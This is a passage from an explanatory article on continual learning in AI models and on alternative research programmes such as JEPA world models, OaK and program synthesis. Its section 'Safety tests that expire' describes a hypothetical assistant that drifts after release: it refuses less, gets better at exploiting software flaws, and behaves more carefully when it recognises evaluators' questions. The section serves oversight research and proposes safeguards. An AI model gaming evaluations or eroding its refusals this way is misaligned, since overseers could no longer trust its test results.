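Each block accumulates corrections computed from recent tokens and applies them only after a fixed number of tokens. If the three blocks update every 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, then over an 8,000-token text the first changes 16 times, the second 4 times and the third once. The first block picks up a new term within a page or two, but later text may soon overwrite it. The third changes rarely enough to keep older material. Training sets the starting weights of all the blocks together, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that this lets a fast block recover lost material from slower ones.

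The extra computation is modest, because only a small share of the weights changes at any moment and the computer can process all the tokens between two updates in parallel.

### The delta rule

Hope, the architecture that the researchers built to demonstrate the idea, also replaces attention with a memory that changes as the model reads. The memory links keys to values, as a phone book links names to numbers. In the simplest case it is a single number M, and multiplying M by the key k should give the value v. One way to store a pair is to add v·k to M, but this fails when the same pair comes up twice. With k = 1 and v = 6, M goes from 0 to 6 and then to 12. The delta rule changes M only in proportion to its error:

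M ← M − η · (M·k − v) · k

With a learning rate η of 0.5, M goes from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching 6. If the value later becomes 10, M moves toward 10. These updates are gradient descent on a squared error, performed while the model reads. In a real network, k and v are long lists of numbers and M is a large table or a small network, so many pairs share the same weights and correcting one pair can still disturb another.

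Hope also produces its own keys, values, learning rate and a number that controls how quickly old content fades, and all of these change as it reads. Behrouz and colleagues tested how much each part of the model mattered by removing or replacing one at a time and measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose from 12.24 to 13.41 when they replaced their version of the delta rule with ordinary gradient descent, and to 13.04 when they removed the continuum memory.

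### How well Hope remembers

The largest Hope model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion weights and learned from 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0% on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer of the same size and 56.8% for Titans, an earlier design whose memory also learns while reading. Hope was much worse than the transformer at recalling exact details, scoring 14.8% against 61.4% on a test of finding the right line among many similar ones in 16,000 tokens. A second version, which keeps ordinary attention and adds only the continuum memory, scored 60.8%.

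The continual-learning experiments used this second version. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, gave their feedforward blocks different update rates and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort texts into categories that arrived a few at a time, such as 77 kinds of request from bank customers. They were more accurate than models using elastic weight consolidation or plain in-context learning.

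In another experiment, models received material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, then had to translate both into English. An ordinary model did far worse than when it had studied each language separately. A model with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores the ordinary model got when it studied the languages separately. The paper shows these results in charts, without tables of scores.

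The language experiment is encouraging, but both languages arrived in one continuous input. It shows that the model can keep earlier material while it reads on, which is easier than keeping a skill through months of separate jobs. In Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) said the approach could "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In the full paper, Behrouz and colleagues are more cautious. They write that forgetting is not solved in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information.

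There is little independent evidence. The programmer smallhours19 notes in *HOPE* that no official code or weights exist, and describes a home-made version with 30.6 million weights, about a fortieth the size of Google's, that trains in about seven hours on one graphics card. It predicted facts planted earlier in a text much better than a control did, even in texts three times longer than those it had trained on. To build it, smallhours19 had to fill in details that the paper leaves open and add measures to keep training stable. The project supports the claim that the mechanism works, but it does not repeat the experiments with the Llama models, so the evidence for those results still comes only from the original team.

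### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Another line of research keeps the standard architecture and changes the training examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers that somebody else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They then tested abilities the training had not covered, such as general knowledge and programming for the language model and opening drawers for the robot. The outcome depends on the training settings,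 so they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities hardly changed as the new one improved, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning they declined, most clearly when the new skill was mathematics.

They looked for something that would predict the amount of forgetting, and the size of the change in the weights did not. What did was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, measured by the KL divergence:

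KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an answer before training, q is its probability afterwards, and the sum covers all possible answers. They studied this in a small network, using pictures of handwritten digits and a game in which any even digit counts as correct for a picture of an even digit. In the invented figures below, which are for a picture of a 4, both trained networks are right 96% of the time.

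| | Answers "4" | Answers "2" | Answers "9" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After rewards for any even answer | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.18 |
| After copying the label "2" | 4% | 92% | 4% | 1.64 |

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Copying pushes the model toward the labelled answer, however different that is from its own. The network in the experiment had also learned to recognise clothes, and the KL divergence on digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of that skill it lost. In the language models, the figure was 71%.

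The strongest evidence comes from a version of copying designed to keep the change small. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels lay closest to the network's original answers and trained it to copy those. This network forgot even less than the one trained with rewards. A language model that copied the answers of a reinforcement-trained model kept as many old abilities as that model did. The advantage therefore comes from the answers the model learns, not from the rewards themselves. The researchers don't yet fully understand why a shift on one task predicts damage to others.

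### A model that teaches itself

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer, which most jobs lack. They often have good examples instead, such as letters that an experienced colleague has written. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use in-context learning to turn such examples into on-policy training. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the same model plays both parts:

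1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher receives the same question with an expert's answer, and a request to respond in its own way.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's.
4. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

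After training, the student should behave without the example as it previously behaved with it. Shenfeld and colleagues show that the method amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward for each token:

reward = ln(probability with the example / probability without it)

If the example raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is −0.7. The example serves as the scorer. This equivalence holds for the loss in their theory, but in practice they got better results by taking the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

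The method works only if the example makes the model a good teacher without changing its behaviour too much. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with a model of 7 billion weights that had to choose the right software tool for each request. It got 42% right by itself and 100% with the expert's answer in its context window. The model could have copied the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of its explanations and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, against 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

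They then trained one model on three skills, one after another. With self-distillation, the model learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Self-distillation was also better than ordinary fine-tuning at teaching the model new facts, taken from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training.

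Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplified model, reasoning is a walk across a map on which most steps are trivial rewordings and a few are the jumps that solve the problem. The teacher's hint contains only the jumps, so self-distillation changes only the weights that control them. Copying a complete solution also changes the weights for the trivial steps, which other tasks need. But the proof assumes that tasks can conflict only over trivial steps, which self-distillation leaves alone, so it doesn't cover cases where two tasks require different jumps from the same point on the map.

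### Weak learning and collapse

Zhu, An and colleagues got much less favourable results in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (October 2026). They tried the method on four models and four subjects, and ordinary fine-tuning taught the new subject better in 14 of the 16 cases. Self-distillation lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at choosing tools from 52.6% to 35.1%, and in biology from 70.8% to 43.9%.

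Self-distillation did preserve old abilities best on three of the four models after training on tools. One of these was Llama, whose average on five general tests stayed at 66.0%. This is weak evidence for the method, because a model that hasn't learned a new skill may also forget less. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student's early answers in an unfamiliar subject are often wrong, and that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable when it has to continue from a wrong answer. They were testing a rival method of their own, in which the student trains on the expert's answer instead of its own but still learns the teacher's probabilities. On average it beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four models, by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

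In *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on a longer sequence of subjects: mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. They compared SDPO, a closely related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt, with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that also trains on the model's own answers.

Self-distillation initially scored higher than reinforcement learning, with 56.4% against 44.7% in mathematics and 65.7% against 56.4% in science. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, barely above its starting score of 32.7%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. When the teacher's weights followed the student's more quickly, the model's scores fell close to zero after the third subject and stayed there. Reinforcement learning finished above its starting scores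 in every category.

Reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole answer, but self-distillation sets a target for every token. These targets carry useful detail, but also the teacher's formatting habits, needless double-checks and mistakes. If the teacher is updated to follow the student, it picks up the habits the student has learned and passes them back, so each round can make them stronger. Wang and colleagues found signs of this loop when they trained the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. Including the reasoning helped with tool use, where it is short and has a fixed format, but hurt in mathematics and science.

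Updating the teacher less often prevented some of the damage. In training on mathematics alone, a teacher that moved 5% of the way toward the student at every step produced a score of 34.4%, while a frozen teacher produced 56.4%. Making the equivalent update once every ten steps, and keeping the teacher fixed in between, produced 55.0%.

These results fit the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Wang and colleagues found that self-distillation changed the model's weights and answers more than reinforcement learning did. Training on a model's own answers seems to protect old skills only if it keeps the changes small. The July study did not test Shenfeld's exact method, but the most stable version it tested, which used a frozen teacher, still lost most of its gains in mathematics.

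### Learning from the current input

Test-time training, which the leading entries in the 2024 ARC contest used on each puzzle, changes a model's weights while somebody is using it. It also works on long texts:

1. The model reads a stretch of the text and predicts each next token.
2. The software measures the errors and takes a gradient step on some of the weights.
3. The model reads the next stretch with its altered weights.
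4. When the job is over, the software restores the original weights.

In December 2025, Arnuv Tandon, Yu Sun and colleagues published a system of this kind called TTT-E2E, with 3 billion weights. Its text predictions improved with longer context in the same way as a full transformer's. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times as fast as the transformer because it did not have to look back over everything it had read. However, the developers first had to train the model to learn well from updates to its weights, which made training on short texts 3.4 times slower than usual.

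Because the weights are reset after test-time training, the model doesn't retain what it learned. Behrouz and colleagues therefore class the method as a form of in-context learning. Hou and colleagues also distinguish continual learning from ordinary computation during use by whether the effects persist.

### A model that writes its own lessons

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* in June 2025, makes lasting changes. The model decides what to train on:

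1. It reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from the passage.
2. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Its score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning that trains the model to write better self-edits.

A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages. Fine-tuning on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding lists that the model wrote raised the score to 39.7% before it had practiced writing them and to 47.0% afterward, slightly more than the 46.3% from lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. A network evidently learns little from one statement of a fact and much more from seeing it stated in several ways. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights practiced choosing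 its own training, which raised its success rate on a small set of simplified ARC puzzles from 20% to 72.5%.

SEAL takes a lot of compute because testing each self-edit requires a separate 30-to-45-second round of fine-tuning, and the practice phase involves a great many tests. Accuracy on earlier passages also declined as the researchers applied one self-edit after another. SEAL improves the material a model trains on, but it still updates the weights by ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to make models forget what they learned earlier.

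### What each method keeps and what it costs

| | What the model learns | What it keeps | Largest model in these tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Categories and languages from a long input | Much of the earlier input | 8 billion weights | Weight updates while reading |
| Self-distillation | Skills and facts from worked examples | Old skills in some tests, very little in others | 8 billion weights | Writing an answer for every training example |
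| Test-time training (TTT-E2E) | The content of the current text | Nothing after the reset | 3 billion weights | Slower initial training |
| SEAL | Facts from a passage | Earlier facts, with a gradual decline | 7 billion weights | A round of fine-tuning for every self-edit it tries |

A new employee learns from unsorted experience, remembers it for months and can still do the old work. None of these methods does all three. Hope handles a stream of input, but its tests stop when the stream ends. Self-distillation makes lasting changes but needs someone to supply good examples. A system might combine SEAL's way of choosing lessons with a gentler way of learning them, though the collapses in the July study show that a method can fail over four subjects even if it looked safe over one.

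All the tests used small models. Larger models lose plasticity later, and they forget less than smaller models that start from the same loss, so the methods may work better at commercial scale. A company whose model's weights learn from each user also has to either store separate changes for everyone or pool them and let one customer's data affect another's answers.

### Forecasts for 2026

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. In February 2026, the company's chief executive, Amodei, said there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

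By early December 2026, no major developer was known to have released a general model whose weights learn from use. In October, Zhu and colleagues still described large language models as systems that developers typically train once and then deploy unchanged. Douglas's forecast looks likely to fail if "solved" means weights that keep learning after release, though it would look better if good notes and long context windows counted as a solution. The deadline for Amodei's forecast has not passed.

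The nearest commercial example is a narrower system from Cursor, which makes a code editor. In September 2025, the company described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Users accept or reject the suggestions, and their choices provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. The company could release a new version and collect the data for the next within about two hours. One such model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. Each version's weights still don't change while people use it, but a version lasts hours instead of months.

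### Safety tests that expire

When a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, it examines the same fixed weights that the public will use. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains how weights that learn from use would undermine this, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malicious software. Afterwards it could change without anyone attacking it:

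- It talks to security researchers, who have good reason to discuss software flaws, and becomes better at exploiting them.
- Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have an honest purpose, so it learns to refuse less often.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behaves more carefully when it sees them.

A model that keeps learning would have changed six months after its safety tests, so the results would no longer describe it accurately. Frequent retesting would not fully solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safe. Investigators would also find it harder to explain an accident, which could come from the original training, later learning or both. Nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a network's weights, whereas people can delete a harmful note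 that an agent has stored.

The initiative suggests several safeguards. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests and require new tests beyond that point. Developers could log everything the model learns, or keep safe behaviour in parts of the network that do not change. Researchers might also learn to check directly whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals are intact, without relying on tests of the model's behaviour, but the tools for this do not exist yet.

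To limit drift, regulators could measure it with the KL divergence, but an average over ordinary conversations could miss the change that matters most. An update as small as the one that stopped Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests might barely affect a model's answers to ordinary requests. Regulators would have to measure drift on dangerous requests in particular, and keep those requests out of the data the model learns from.

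## Proposals to learn from the world instead of from text

Self-distillation and SEAL try to keep a language model learning, but four other research programmes don't start from a language model. Yann LeCun wants networks to learn from video how the physical world behaves. Rich Sutton and David Silver want agents to learn from the results of their own actions. Bernhard Schölkopf and Yoshua Bengio want networks whose parts match separate causes, and Chollet wants systems that search for short programs. All four took shape before 2026, when language-model agents began doing things these researchers had expected would require a different method.

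### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, then left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes a July talk in which LeCun said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but would not lead to real intelligence.

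He attributes the problem to the kind of data. A company statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) describes data from cameras and other sensors as continuous, high-dimensional and noisy. AMI says that generative models, which learn by producing the data itself, do not work well on such data because much of it is unpredictable.

Suppose a camera films a ball rolling past a tree in the wind, and each of 10,000 leaf pixels is equally likely to be light (1) or dark (0) in the next frame. A network trained to minimize the squared error on each pixel does best by predicting 0.5 for every leaf pixel, which turns the tree into a grey blur. The error is then 0.25 per leaf pixel, or 2,500 in total. If the ball covers 100 pixels, predicting it in completely the wrong place adds only about 200. Most of the loss therefore comes from unpredictable leaf pixels.

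A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts features instead. One network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, its features. Another, the predictor, uses the features of the visible part to predict those of a hidden part. The loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted features and the ones the encoder produces for the hidden part. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the encoder's features are (0.5, 0.8), the loss is the average of 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.2. The encoder can keep the ball and leave out the leaves, since including them would only make its features harder to predict.

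This loss is zero for an encoder that gives every picture the same features, because those features are perfectly predictable. Researchers call this collapse. Meta's 2025 model V-JEPA 2 prevents it by taking the target features from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and by sending no gradient through that copy. Newer JEPAs use a penalty called SIGReg, which is low only when the features of different pictures spread out in a bell curve in every direction. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, found that on one test task, simple formulas could recover nothing from an earlier model's features without SIGReg.

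### Sixty-two hours of robot video

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor also received the arm's position and movements, so it learned how the encoder's features change after a given movement. The robot videos had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

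To use the arm, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into features.
2. The software makes up 800 possible movements, and the predictor estimates the features that would follow each one.
3. The software keeps the movements whose predicted features come closest to the goal, makes up 800 more around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
4. The arm carries out the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

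The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. The table compares the results with those of Octo, a robot model that learns by copying human operators.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
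| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The figures are rough because there were so few attempts. The arm apparently did better at picking up a cup and moving it than at the easier task of just grasping it. A person also helped with the longer tasks by supplying two photographs of intermediate stages, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

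The best support for LeCun's argument is a comparison with Cosmos, a video generator that the team adapted to the same arm. Planning each movement took four minutes with generated video, against 16 seconds with features, and with Cosmos the arm never managed to pick up an object and place it. Because generating video is slow, the planner could consider only 80 candidate movements per round. But Cosmos was a video model from early 2025, and the researchers believed this was the first attempt to control a robot with it.

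### Planning further ahead

Errors build up when a model predicts from its own predictions, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. To address this, AMI's *H-JEPA* (2026) stacks several JEPAs. The top level predicts far ahead and sets a subgoal for the level below, which works out how to reach it, so no person has to supply the intermediate photographs. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) reports that three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% on Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a maze by sight. *RoboJEPA* (2026), also from AMI, scales predictors up to 8 billion weights across several kinds of robot and reports a scaling law that links computing power to planning performance. If other groups confirm it, the law will support Sutton's bitter lesson as much as LeCun's choice of architecture.

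Fu and colleagues made planning faster in another way. Their model, which has only 17 million weights, learns to propose promising actions as well as predict their results, so the search starts from sensible plans. It succeeded 93.5% of the time on average across ten simulated tasks, against 50.9% for an earlier JEPA, and planned about 32 times as fast. It was less reliable with distant goals. When they moved the goal 100 steps away in four of the tasks, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, against 10.9% for the earlier model.

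Generative models have also improved since LeCun made his case. They avoid the grey blur by drawing one possible future in detail instead of averaging all of them. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that produces up to a minute of video and keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions. Runway's *Praxis-1* uses a video generator's training to control real robots. Fu and colleagues describe another system that trains on predicting video but skips generating it when the robot has to act, which removes much of the delay that slowed Cosmos. The claim that generative models cannot handle continuous data is therefore no longer convincing. But there is still evidence that features are the better basis for planning. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study which found that a video model's features are useful for choosing actions because the model is trained to predict rather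 than to reconstruct.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*, reports an October study in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. Robot trials are a more direct test, because a better picture matters only if a system can use it.

### The teenager and the toddler

LeCun often argues that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with millions of hours of recorded driving have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The 20 hours don't include the time the teenager spent learning everything they already know. With nine hours of sleep a night, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours, many of them in cars. The teenager is also not yet a good driver. In the United States, drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes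 per mile as older drivers.

The machines are also better than the argument suggests. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 100 million miles by late 2025, and the company reports that they have far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. But they operate only in certain cities, and they don't rely on learning alone. The 2025 edition of Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* points out that a Waymo car keeps a 3D model of its surroundings that contains many assumptions written by engineers.

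LeCun would accept the point about the 93,000 hours, because his theory is that years of watching make the 20 hours possible. V-JEPA 2 follows the same pattern, training on a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. But a million hours is more than ten times what the teenager has had, and the robot could grasp a box only a quarter of the time. Internet video is a poor substitute for a childhood because nobody in it responds to the viewer, and the encoder is tiny compared with a brain. Even so, LeCun's own system has not closed the efficiency gap he criticizes in other systems.

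Dina's headline version of LeCun's argument is that a four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT. LeCun has explained the arithmetic in other talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million nerve fibres from the eyes carry roughly a byte each per second. That makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But bytes are a bad measure of how much there is to learn, because one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. Children who are blind from birth receive none of this data, and they still learn to talk and reason much as other children do.

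Language shows the gap more clearly. A four-year-old has heard perhaps 30 million words, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly half a million times as much. The blind child's success suggests that extra visual data does not explain most of this difference. More likely, the difference comes from how children learn and what they are born expecting, as Lake and colleagues argued in 2016. Watching more video would not necessarily give a machine either.

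### Agents that never stop learning

Sutton and Silver see text as limited because it records other people's experience. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", an essay from April 2025, they argued that the most useful human data would soon run out and that a system cannot get beyond what people already know by imitating them. They wanted agents to learn over years from a continuous stream of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world. A health assistant's reward, for example, might depend on the user's heart rate and sleep rather than on a rater's opinion of the advice. Their main example was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics program, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

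Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain their "big world hypothesis" that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's knowledge can only be approximate and has to keep updating. Updating helps even when the rules of the world stay the same. For example, suppose the temperature is 20 degrees every day for half the year and 0 degrees for the other half, and an agent can remember only one number. The best fixed number is 10, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. An agent that moves its number a tenth of the way toward each day's temperature is wrong by about 1 degree on average, because it catches up within weeks of each change.

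An agent with a calendar and enough memory for two numbers could stop learning and make no mistakes. How strongly the hypothesis counts against frozen models therefore depends on how much they can store and what they can look up. Training gives a language model a great deal of information about seasons, and its context window lets it follow today's weather, but it has no such information about a particular firm's customers.

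Sutton's proposed design, OaK, stands for "options and knowledge". He presented it in August 2025, and it builds up skills in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent constructs features of its experience, such as "standing at a door".
2. It sets itself the task of bringing about a feature that seems valuable.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk until you reach the door".
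4. It learns a model of the option, such as where it ends up and how long it takes.
5. It plans with these models, in steps of whole options instead of single movements, and learns from the results which features are worth keeping.

H-JEPA also plans in large steps, but its designers fix the number of levels, whereas an OaK agent would invent its own goals. All of OaK's parts are meant to learn continually, and each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent adjusts. Sutton presented OaK as a vision and said it still needs deep networks that can learn continually without breaking down, a problem his group has worked on with continual backpropagation.

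His claims go well beyond these results. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, but that method does not protect old skills. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can draw 700 watts.

The strongest results for learning from experience come from small worlds. AlphaZero, which Silver's group at DeepMind built in 2017, mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, with no human games. KataGo learned Go the same way, and its blind spot for rings of stones is evidence for Sutton's view that practice in a self-made world is a poor replacement for experience in the real one. Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake", which is too strong, since AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs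 it had produced itself. A proof checker judges a proof correctly whoever wrote it, so it can catch mistakes that an opponent with the same blind spot as the learner would miss.

Language-model developers have adopted part of this programme. Their models learn from experience through reinforcement learning, for example by writing a program, running it and using the outcome as feedback. But the models still start from human text and normally stop learning at release. Sutton estimates that they amount to about a quarter of intelligence, though he gives no method for measuring this. Silver left DeepMind in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build agents that learn from experience without starting from human data. A general agent from either company that matched a language model would be much better evidence for this approach than success at any board game.

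### Causes as separate parts

Pearl's methods start from variables that somebody has already chosen, such as severity and recovery. In "Toward Causal Representation Learning" (2021), Schölkopf, Bengio and colleagues propose that a network find such variables for itself in raw pictures and keep a separate mechanism for each cause. They argue that when the world changes, usually only a few mechanisms change, so a system with separate parts could relearn those and keep the rest.

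Suppose half the towns in one country are at high altitude. High towns have an 80% chance of being cold and low towns a 20% chance, so a cold town has an 80% chance of being high. In another country, only a tenth of the towns are high. Altitude affects temperature in the same way there, because the physics is the same, but a cold town now has only a 31% chance of being high. A network that stores the share of high towns and the effect of altitude on temperature has to relearn only the share, while a network that stores how to guess altitude from temperature has to relearn everything.

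The difference grows with the number of values each variable can take. With ten bands of altitude and ten of temperature, the causal version relearns 9 numbers and the reversed version 99. In 2019 Bengio and others used this difference to find out which of two variables is the cause. They trained a model in each direction, changed the cause, and checked which model adapted faster.

Anirudh Goyal, Bengio and colleagues built a network called Recurrent Independent Mechanisms from several small modules. Only a few modules are active at any moment, and they exchange little information. After training to repeat a sequence following a pause of 50 steps, the network could still do so after a pause of 200, while standard recurrent networks failed.

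That task is small and artificial, as are most of the successes. There is also a theoretical obstacle. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can reliably separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data without built-in assumptions, and they trained more than 12,000 models to show that the problem occurs in practice. The hospital's records posed the same difficulty. The network needs interventions, data from several environments, or a good guess about how the world is organised.

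Large language models have some of what Schölkopf and Bengio propose, though nobody designed them for it. Their training text comes from many environments and describes interventions. Many of these models also send each token through only a few of their modules, but engineers chose this design to save computing power, and the modules do not represent causes. Redhardt's plain networks learned to recombine modules without any modular design, which weakens the case for building one in. Vafa's orbit network supports Schölkopf and Bengio's proposal better, because it predicted the motion of planets very well but had no separate law of force that could be reused for a new question.

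### Searching for short programs

In his textbook, Chollet divides abstraction into two kinds. One compares things by how alike they are, as when we recognise a beetle because it resembles others we have seen. The other looks for exactly the same structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and writes one function for both. Chollet says that deep learning is good at the first and has almost no ability for the second. He gives the example of a network trained to sort lists of five numbers, which needs a huge number of examples, still makes mistakes, and must be retrained for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of code can sort a list of any length.

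Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that reproduces a few examples. The earlier puzzle with the red and blue cells needs a three-step program that finds the red shape, finds the blue shape, and slides one toward the other until they touch. Longer programs are hard to find because the number of candidates grows so quickly. With 50 basic operations there are 125,000 programs of three steps, but 15.6 billion of six steps and about 10¹⁷ of ten. He wants a neural network to guide the search, as experience guides a programmer. If the network narrows each choice to five operations, the ten-step search shrinks to about 10 million programs, which a computer can test.

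DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, had already combined these ideas. It wrote programs, turned recurring pieces of them into new operations, and trained a network to guide its next search. Starting with general tools for handling lists, it learned to write most of the formulas in a collection of basic physics laws. Chollet imagines AI systems sharing a library of this kind, so that only one of them has to solve each problem. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded Ndea to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning.

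Chollet's proposed method, program synthesis with learned guidance, has done better than his diagnosis of language models. He wrote that they were "entirely incapable" of composing functions and could not produce new programs for unfamiliar situations, and he put their accuracy at adding large numbers at about 70%. A year later the leading models added 100-digit numbers without a mistake, and agents did well in the ARC contests by writing and revising programs, which is a form of program synthesis. Chollet expected interest in learned guidance to grow over 10 to 20 years, but the guidance in these agents came from language models, which he had called static databases.

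He could answer that his criticism was aimed at models that answer at once, and that these systems search while they work on a problem, which was his point. The textbook makes that distinction too, and it says OpenAI's o3 shows signs of real reasoning. But the search now happens largely inside one trained network, and nobody had to add the library of operations or the separate search algorithm that he described.

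### A game on a grid and a cup on a table

Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 counts most against the diagnosis in Chollet's textbook, because Astra wrote new programs for games it had not seen. It also weakens LeCun's claim that language models cannot plan with a model of the world, and Schölkopf and Bengio's expectation that adapting to a changed situation requires parts designed to handle causes. Later levels of the games recombine earlier mechanics, and Astra handled them in few actions. But these games differ from V-JEPA 2's robot task in ways that matter to these research programmes.

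| | ARC-AGI-3 game | V-JEPA 2's robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| What the system sees | 4,096 cells, each exactly one of 16 colours | A camera picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with shadows and clutter |
| What it can do | Press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo | Choose seven continuous numbers for position, angle and grip |
| What an action leads to | The same result every time | A result that depends on friction, angle and exact grip |
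| After a mistake | Undo | The cup may be on the floor |

Astra could describe a game completely in a line of notes, but no such line can capture the angle at which a finger should meet the rim of a cup. The result therefore does not affect LeCun's argument about continuous and noisy data. It also does not test Sutton's argument, because Astra's weights did not change during the games.

The games also show little about learning from limited experience, because Astra's training included far more text than any human player could read in a lifetime.

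The four programmes are still most likely to be proved right in robotics, though perhaps not for long. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced a model in October that the company says can control two-armed robots it was not trained on, in tasks it has not been shown. It is one of a family of models that jointly predict the world and the robot's actions, many of which are built on video generators. An announcement is weak evidence, and a good trial would measure success in homes and workshops that the company did not choose. Chollet's textbook mentions one such trial, proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar kitchen and makes a cup of coffee.
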